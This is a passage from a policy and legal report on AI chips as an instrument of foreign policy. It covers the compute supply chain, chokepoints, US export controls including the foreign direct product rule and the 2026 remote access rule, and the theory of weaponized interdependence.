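# AI chips as a tool of foreign policy and their status in international law

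## What computing power is and how it crosses borders

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. They either buy specialised chips or rent time on someone else's chips over a network. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most capable of these chips to China. This rule, a form of export control, works far beyond US borders because a few firms in a few states supply these chips to the whole world. Governments now deny chips to rivals, sell them to friends and trade access to them for other things. The international rules that might limit these practices cover trade, the reach of national law and coercion, and they are all older than the technology.

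An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor that exceeds the performance limits in US export rules. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell series are the best-known examples. The models behind chatbots and image generators consist of billions of numbers called parameters, and training or running a model means repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers. Much of this work can be split into independent calculations. An AI chip does thousands of them at once, while an ordinary computer's main processor does a few at a time.

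A single chip is far too slow to train the largest AI models. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. One H100 would need 10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to complete a run of that size. Thirty thousand H100s would need 39 days if none sat idle, but in practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from each other.

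Producing an answer with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training the model, but memory becomes the constraint. A model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, and an H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes. One copy of the model therefore needs eight chips, and a popular service runs many copies.

Developers have increased training compute at least as much by using more chips as by using better ones. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33% from longer training runs and 27% from better chips. A buyer who can only get less capable chips can therefore make up some of the difference by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity.

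### From design to rented chip

The supply chain starts with design, most of which is done by American companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the five biggest designers had delivered about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia designed about half of them, and its chips supplied more than 66% of the world's working AI capacity. Google came second, mainly with chips for its own data centres. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

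Engineers lay out these designs with specialised software. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the US-based design software arm of Germany's Siemens supply most of it.

Nvidia owns no factory that could make its chips. Chip factories print circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit's pattern onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) puts ASML's share of the wider lithography market at about 90%. Factories also need machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. The leading makers of these are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan, each of which faces more competition than ASML does.

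Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then fabricates the chips. According to Heyes, it has between two-thirds and a little over 70% of the market for making other companies' designs. That figure covers chips of every kind, but TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is building others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all of it. In a step called packaging, TSMC joins the memory and processor on a thin silicon layer with far denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) take 80–85% of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging,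 and that they took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. By then, memory had grown to about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs.

Finished chips go into data centres. This is the stage where most firms and states can take part, but Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the last stage, some owners rent out their chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, a 2026 analysis of data-centre locations, ranks Microsoft second worldwide with about 20%.

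A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that the state with authority over them can cut others off. EUV lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging are all chokepoints, and the states with authority over them are the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The main constraint on production also shifts, from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025. China has a strong position further up the supply chain because it processes nearly 90% of the world's rare earths and produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, according to Heyes.

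### Shipped hardware and remote access

Computing power crosses borders as hardware or as a service. Exporters declare hardware, and customs officers on both sides record its type and value. Trade statistics built from these records allowed Federal Reserve staff (2026) to chart the world's AI-related imports month by month from January 2022.

A shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' customs records, so anyone can compare them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a digest of the institute's research, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics also disagree for more ordinary reasons, so the gap is only a clue that smuggling occurred.

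Remote access lets a customer in one country use chips in another over a network. The customer opens an account with a provider, chooses how many chips it wants and where, and uploads its code and data. Once the chips have trained a model, the customer downloads it or leaves it there and sends it questions. Only data crosses the border, and customs offices do not log it, so this use does not appear in trade records as a shipment of chips.

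When a customer rents chips through the cloud, the provider keeps the records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider can learn without reading its customers' files. The provider has billing details and basic technical data on how hard the hardware is working, which would probably let it tell whether a job is a large training run and how much compute the job has used. It cannot tell what data went into the training unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. A government that wants to know who is using chips abroad therefore depends on a company, often a foreign one, to keep the right records and hand them over.

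Renting compute is ordinary business. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Chinese companies can rent compute abroad in the same way.

An invented case, the Johor example, shows the difference. A Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, and rents 1,000 H200 chips there to a company headquartered in China. Nvidia designed the chips in the United States and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Malaysian customs recorded the hardware when it arrived, but no customs office recorded when the Chinese company started using it.

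### Why governments reach for chips

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to control any of them. According to the standard explanation, chips are the better target because a chip is a physical object in one place, while anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model and still have the original. This explanation comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which credits T. Hwang with an early version of the argument in 2018.

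The argument for governing AI through computing power, or compute, rests on four properties. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a big building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds the hardware can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because chips and the operations they perform can be counted. Finally, very few firms control the key steps in its supply chain.

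The properties hold best for large clusters of chips that belong to their user. Under remote access, the building in Johor is still visible, but outsiders cannot see who is using the chips, and the operator decides whom to exclude. Single chips are much harder to detect than clusters. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, a wide range that reflects how hard smuggled chips are to track.

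The usual unit of computing power, the H100-equivalent, is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Peak speed does not measure useful work, and a chip that excels at one task may do badly at another. The unit is good enough for comparing national totals, but the choice of measure matters a great deal when deciding whether a particular chip falls above or below a legal limit.

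Chips also age, so a country that stockpiles them still has to buy more later, which helps whoever controls the supply. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. But Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms can reduce the compute a given capability needs, that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that controls give their targets a reason to build a separate supply chain.

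### Where the compute is and who owns it

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. From customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. A separate Epoch AI tally of known chip clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The two methods are prone to different errors, so their agreement makes the estimate of the American share more credible. The Chinese share is much less certain. Federal Reserve staff treat the cluster figures for China as a lower bound, and if Epoch's median estimate of smuggling is right, smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute.

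Three years earlier, researchers could only count locations. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They listed every "cloud region", a group of linked data centres that a customer can select by location, and noted which of five Nvidia chips each one offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips.

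China led by that count, with 27 regions to America's 22, but a region with a handful of old chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands of new ones, and the providers keep the quantities secret. The type of chip was more informative. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then the newest chip, were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Malaysia's only region used a 2017 model.

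The follow-up, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, covered nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the study found 225 regions, 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training. Some of the increase since 2023 must come from the three extra providers, but the list of host countries has barely grown and still excludes most of the world.

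A map of data centres also doesn't show who operates them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Chinese companies operated 8% of projects and 5% of value. The 48% could well be too low, since the researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the value. It could also be inaccurate because they used announced investment as a stand-in for compute, and some projects may never open.

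So a state can have some control over the same chips in several ways. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by researchers at Oxford and Aalto, distinguishes three: how much compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms whose chips are inside. In the Johor example, the chips are in Malaysia and a Malaysian firm owns them, but they contain US technology. China's only link to them is the customer. If Microsoft replaced the Malaysian owner, the United States would have control through both ownership and technology, even though the chips would stay in Malaysia.

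A hold in this sense is a reason a government can give for making rules. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether anyone obeys those rules depends on the government's power to enforce them, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states involved.

### Treaty and custom

International law binds states mainly through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It binds all states except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. No treaty mentions compute, though trade treaties cover chips like any other goods. The closest wording is probably in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific states, which generally forbids its members to make foreign businesses use or place "computing facilities" on their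 territory as a condition of doing business there. That clause covers where servers are located and gives nobody a right to buy or rent them. Custom is no more specific, because state practice on AI chips goes back only to 2022 and comes largely from the United States and a few allies. Any legal limit on withholding compute therefore has to come from rules that states made for other purposes.

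## How the United States controls chips outside its territory

Before a company ships an AI chip, it has to work out whether US export rules cover the chip, whether they still cover it outside the United States, and whether the sale needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. They apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", in which an item gets a new user or a new use inside one foreign country. BIS now relies on in-country transfers to extend its hardware rules to cloud computing.

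The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so a licence requirement is not a ban. BIS can also change how it reviews applications without changing who has to apply. It did this in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some H200 sales to China possible.

### Which chips the rules cover

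BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, take the operations a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The H100 has the same rating, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026), a legal commentary on the newest chip rule. Nvidia advertises about twice as many operations per second because it includes the speedup from skipping zeros, which the regulations exclude.

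The formula includes bit length because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. An H200 performs about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, but each 16-bit operation counts twice as much, so the TPP is the same.

The main limit applies to data-centre chips with 4,800 TPP or more, and the H200 has more than three times that. Another limit applies to performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one big chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sell them together.

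BIS set these limits after its first attempt failed. The original rule of October 2022 covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same processing power. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) dropped the connection test and added the density limit. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under a lower threshold of 2,400 for chips of medium density. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence.

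TPP also leaves out memory. The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, which makes the H200 considerably better at running large models. TPP is better suited to controlling the training of models than the use of finished ones.

### How a chip made in Taiwan falls under US law

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment from there to Malaysia never enters the United States. US controls cover it anyway because of the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rule has several versions for different goods and buyers. Each version applies only if a transaction meets all three of its tests.

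The first test concerns the product. For AI chips, the item must exceed the performance limits or be a server containing chips that do.

The second test concerns the inputs. An item meets it by being the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, which Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains as the immediate result of using them. An item also meets it by coming from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of US technology. The item doesn't need to contain any American parts. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, it is enough that the item was made on a machine designed in the United States.

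The H200 meets this test on several grounds, since Nvidia designed it in the United States and TSMC makes it with American machines. A chip designed in China would usually meet it too if TSMC made it, because TSMC would use the same machines. Chips from a leading-edge factory would be free of US controls only if the factory replaced its machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and its customers replaced their design software from Synopsys and Cadence.

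The third test concerns where the item is going or who will use it, and this is the part that BIS has changed most.

The Commerce Department introduced the rule in 1959 to keep goods made abroad from American technical data out of communist countries. It remained fairly obscure until the dispute over Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign firms and bodies that nobody may supply with specified items without a licence. American companies had to stop selling to Huawei, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips in Taiwan.

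In May 2020 BIS extended the direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. BIS stopped this in August by extending the rule to any foreign item made with the listed US inputs if Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. TSMC delivered its last chips to Huawei in September 2020, giving up one of its largest customers.

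The Huawei version of the rule applied to one company and its affiliates. In October 2022 BIS added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China. It then found that Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the October 2023 revision extended licence requirements to more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

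The 2023 revision also made the licence requirement depend on where the buyer was headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore now needed the same licence as its parent in Shanghai. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes as clarifying a requirement in force since November 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule again in December 2024, adding versions for chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). These versions can cover a foreign machine just because it contains one American chip, and BIS tells exporters to presume that every such machine contains one.

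Finally, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the destination test for advanced AI chips to every country. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but it kept the worldwide test, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip that is fast enough and made with the listed American inputs is therefore under US controls in every country, though sales to most friendly countries still do not need a licence.

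### Why foreign companies comply

BIS cannot search a factory in Taiwan or seize servers in Malaysia unless the local authorities agree. But it can stop American companies from supplying a foreign firm, and for firms that depend on American products this is usually worse than a fine.

In 2018 the US Bureau of Industry and Security decided that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. It issued a denial order, which barred ZTE from receiving any goods under US export controls. Within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. It recovered only because the US government agreed to lift the order, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

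The Entity List works in a similar way, but BIS can adjust it for each firm. A footnote beside a firm's name can apply a version of the direct product rule, so that foreign suppliers need a licence as well as American ones. BIS attached such a footnote when it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries in October 2023. Chip factories anywhere then needed a licence to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS added another 140 entities in December 2024. Most were Chinese, but some were companies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so firms based in allied countries can be listed too.

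The list restricts only the firms it names, so a listed firm can try to buy through a subsidiary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not listed. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Weeks later, as part of a trade truce with China, it suspended this change until 9 November 2026 and kept the option of prolonging the suspension (BIS, 2025).

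Companies that break the rules can also face civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and a court can impose up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. The best-known fine under the direct product rule was against Seagate, a hard drive maker with its main offices in California and most of its factories in Asia.

Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba were the only companies in the world making hard drives when BIS extended the rule in August 2020. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate continued and became its only supplier of hard drives. By September 2021, Seagate had sold Huawei more than 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion.

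The dispute was about the inputs test. Seagate had looked only at the last stage of production when deciding whether its drives were the product of covered equipment. BIS held that every essential stage counted, including earlier ones at which Seagate used machines built with US technology. In April 2023 Seagate settled for $300 million, payable over five years, then the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own. The settlement also included a suspended five-year denial order, which would cut off Seagate's American supplies if it broke the terms.

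Seagate's case is good evidence of how widely BIS reads the rule, but weaker evidence that BIS can discipline foreign companies, since Seagate had offices and assets in the United States and could hardly have refused to pay. TSMC's decision to drop Huawei is better evidence of that power. TSMC gave up a large customer before BIS had punished anyone under the new rule, presumably because it could not run its factories without American suppliers.

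### From selling chips to renting them out

Until late 2026, companies headquartered in China could apparently rent advanced AI chips abroad without a licence, although they needed one to buy them. Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of the chips, and data centres there rented some of them to Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because a cloud company does not send customers hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited.

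The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed course in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), known here as the remote access rule. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Reports disagree about its date because BIS announced it on 15 November 2026, put it on public display the next day and published it on 19 November. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual for an export rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

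The text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" throughout because an executive order required agencies to write this in place of "artificial intelligence". The change does not affect which chips the rule covers.

The main provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a US ally. None of the usual licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides applications case by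 case.

Because this hardware rule covers in-country transfers, it can also apply to a service. If a data centre bought its chips years ago for local customers and now wants to rent them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, although nothing is shipped. The data centre's owner or operator therefore needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid this requirement. The regulations' ordinary "de minimis" provisions can exempt a foreign product with a small enough share of US content, but they do not apply under section 744.24.

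WilmerHale doubts that Congress gave BIS this much power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers the movement of items, and BIS had itself supported a bill to add remote access to its authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that authority. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones, and the control does formally regulate the chips. The disagreement depends on whether a company that rents a chip counts as its user, and BIS's earlier advice suggests that it does not. A company will have difficulty arguing the point in an American court, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agency rules.

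### How much compute, and for whom

According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s or H200s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 B300s to exceed 12 million TPP. As chips improve, data centres will therefore be able to rent fewer of them to Chinese companies without a licence, unless BIS raises the limit.

This limit is low by the standards of the largest AI developers. Even at their peak 8-bit speed, 757 H200s would take more than two years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the 2023 executive order required a report. They could still train a much smaller model or run a finished one for many users.

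TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to how much compute a customer can use at one time, not in total. A Chinese company could rent 750 H200s for a year and stay under the limit, but it would exceed the limit by renting 1,500 for a month, even though that would provide only a sixth as much computing.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites. BIS adds up the compute of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A digital connection is enough to link them. It is less clear whether BIS will also combine the compute that several unrelated Chinese companies each rent in small amounts. Morrison Foerster summarises the limit as applying to compute provided to "companies", while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to "a company".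 Until BIS clarifies this, a careful operator will count all the companies' compute together.

The rule also covers intermediaries. A Japanese firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as providing access for that company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule as also covering firms that supply models to Chinese companies, which could affect ordinary software businesses whose customers include Chinese firms.

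### Checking the customer's customers

Chip sellers rarely know who uses a data centre, so the rule makes them find out. Under the regulations, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable. A seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge has to collect the data centre's checks on its customers. These checks must establish whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

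The ownership checks are broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. For instance, a Singapore company controlled by an investor in Beijing has no Chinese parent company but would show up in the checks. Holland & Knight thinks BIS is treating control as part of the definition of a parent. BIS says the broad checks are meant to prevent Chinese firms from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off subsidiaries.

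According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships chips without needing a licence must also tell the recipient that it will need a licence itself if it later provides more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies. BIS can also impose the licence requirement directly by notifying a party that particular items carry too high a risk, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Nvidia received this kind of notice about the H20.

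BIS gets companies to do much of its enforcement. A cloud provider can identify large customers from its records, and a chip seller can refuse to supply a provider that won't share that information. This enforcement is weakest against a customer that lies about who owns it, because neither the provider nor the seller has the powers of a police force or a tax office.

### Exemptions and existing services

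Section 744.24 exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS exempts them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption requires an online report, and the chips must be used for nothing else. A Chinese shopping company that rents 2,000 H200s to suggest products by day would lose the exemption if it trained a chatbot on them at night.

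Data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Under the wording of the rule, they must have the licence by then, and applying in time is not enough. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The United States can carry out this threat by restricting the supply of new chips, without any power over the chips already installed. Losing that supply would seriously harm a data centre that competes on having the latest hardware within a few years.

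An operator that stays below 12 million TPP can still fall under an older rule, which has no such limit and which BIS has reinterpreted. Since 2023, that rule, section 744.23, has required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. Most companies understood this to mean chips delivered to such an entity. BIS now says the words always covered chips for a data centre abroad if a Chinese company was its only remote user or used more than half of its compute. BIS advises companies that followed the narrower reading to report themselves.

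Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and the contrast with the earlier advice on cloud services supports that view. It is hard to see how a company could have known in 2024 that it needed this licence. Even so, few companies that depend on American chips will want to challenge BIS's claims.

### The five countries and the foundries

The remote access rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China too high there. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets monthly reporting requirements. As A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's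 national security adviser.

Holland & Knight adds the UAE to this list, while Morrison Foerster, Katten and A&O Shearman do not. The November rule's summary names only the five. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes a separate rule of July 2026 that probably explains the disagreement. That rule gave the UAE a generally more favourable status but kept a licence requirement for AI chips. UAE government agencies, certain American AI companies and other approved firms are exempt. An exporter supplying AI chips to anyone else in the UAE therefore needs a licence, whichever law firm is right about the November rule.

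BIS also announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. These would affect a whole country, including companies that had followed every rule.

The last part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. When a foundry such as TSMC receives an order for an advanced logic chip, it must presume the chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or meets certain conditions. BIS has now removed some ways to overcome this presumption. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in countries outside a favoured group, and mentions Israel in particular, so a measure aimed at China also affects the chip industry of a close American partner.

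### The Johor example under the new rule

In the Johor example, a Malaysian company rents 1,000 H200s to a company headquartered in China. The chips exceed the performance limits, and the foreign direct product rule covers them because of their American design and the equipment TSMC used to make them. Together they have 1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP, about a third more than the limit.

If the rental began before 19 November 2026, the Malaysian company has to obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. If it wants to start a new rental with chips it already owns, it needs the licence first. If it has yet to buy the chips, its supplier needs a licence to ship them to Malaysia, even if all the company's customers are Malaysian.

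Small changes to the facts give different results:

| Change to the example | Compute provided | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| None: 1,000 H200s at one site | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| 757 H200s | 11.98 million TPP | No |
| 500 H200s at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million TPP in total | Yes |
| 500 H200s at each of two unconnected sites | 7.9 million TPP per site | No |
| 223 B300s | 12.04 million TPP | Yes |
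| 1,000 H200s, used only to recommend products | 15.8 million TPP | No, if the required report is filed |
| 1,000 H200s, with a US-owned operator | 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
| 1,000 H200s at a site in Virginia | 15.8 million TPP | No |

The older control still matters with 757 chips or with two unconnected sites. If the Malaysian company has 3,000 chips at its site and rents 757 of them to the Chinese company, the Chinese share is about a quarter, which does not meet BIS's 50% test. If the site has only 1,000 chips, the same rental takes up about three-quarters of its compute, and on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence.

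The owner's nationality affects only how the chips get into Malaysia. An American owner's suppliers could ship chips to Johor without the new Malaysian licence, subject to the monthly reports, but renting 1,000 of them to the Chinese company would still require the same permission.

The remote access rule, section 744.24, applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Chips installed in the United States have undergone none of these, so the rule's text does not cover compute rented from American data centres, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company using 1,000 chips in Johor could instead rent the same number from a provider in Virginia, and the rule would not require a licence.

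## What governments use chip access to obtain

A government that can refuse an export licence can also grant one in exchange for something. Since 2022 the United States has used its control over AI chips to hold back China's armed forces, raise revenue, tie other governments to American technology and win trade concessions from Beijing. These aims can conflict. For example, requiring a payment to the US Treasury of a quarter of a chip's value raises revenue but does not reduce any danger in selling that chip to China.

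### Power over a network

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) named this kind of leverage "weaponized interdependence". *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

Farrell and Newman studied economic power by looking at the whole network of economic ties, whereas earlier theories were based on the size of a country's market or its dependence on another country for a particular good. Companies tend to connect to the supplier or service that already has the most connections, because it is cheaper and has learned from its other customers. Over time, a few firms become hubs that nearly everyone uses. Companies create these hubs to save money, but states with authority over the hubs can use them for political ends.

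A state can cut others off from a hub. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect the information that passes through the hub. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. If they agreed, the United States and its European allies could collect information from SWIFT and exclude a country's banks from it. On the internet, the United States could get data from American companies but had no domestic institutions that could make those companies cut off other states.

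A hub is useful to a state only if there are few hubs and their users have no good substitute. The state also needs legal or physical authority over the hubs, and domestic institutions that can exercise it. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries' governments may have to act together.

AI chips meet these conditions unusually well, since nobody can quickly replace the few firms at the chokepoints and BIS has the legal power to stop shipments. The suppliers are spread over several countries, but the foreign direct product rule partly removes Washington's need for its allies' consent.

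*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli 2026) calls compute almost a textbook case of both effects. That seems right about chokepoints but too strong about information. BIS had no general way to learn who was renting chips from a Malaysian data centre until its November 2026 rule required chip sellers to ask.

Another difference is that a bank suffers as soon as it loses access to SWIFT, because it needs the messaging service for every payment. Chip controls, by contrast, affect a country's future purchases far more than the computing power it already has, so they give the most leverage over buyers that want to expand quickly.

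### Denial

The United States first used its position simply to keep chips from China. When BIS announced the October 2022 controls, it justified them by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve military planning and decisions. BIS also mentioned human rights abuses.

A few weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim. He said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some key technologies, including advanced chips. It had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead.

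A government worried only about weapons could block chip sales to military buyers and still allow sales to an online retailer, but one that wants the largest possible lead in AI would have to block the retailer too, since it might train a leading model. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied its 2022 controls to every buyer in China. It gave a military justification, arguing that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces made civilian and military users hard to separate. That argument has some force, but it also makes it hard to distinguish the controls' military purpose from an economic one.

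Denying China access in peacetime also leaves the United States with less to threaten to withhold in a crisis. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten 2026) argues that chokepoints with no substitute can deter a war over Taiwan, because China would lose access to production it cannot replace. But that threat is weaker if China has already lost access to the best chips and machines.

### Charging for the H20 and H200

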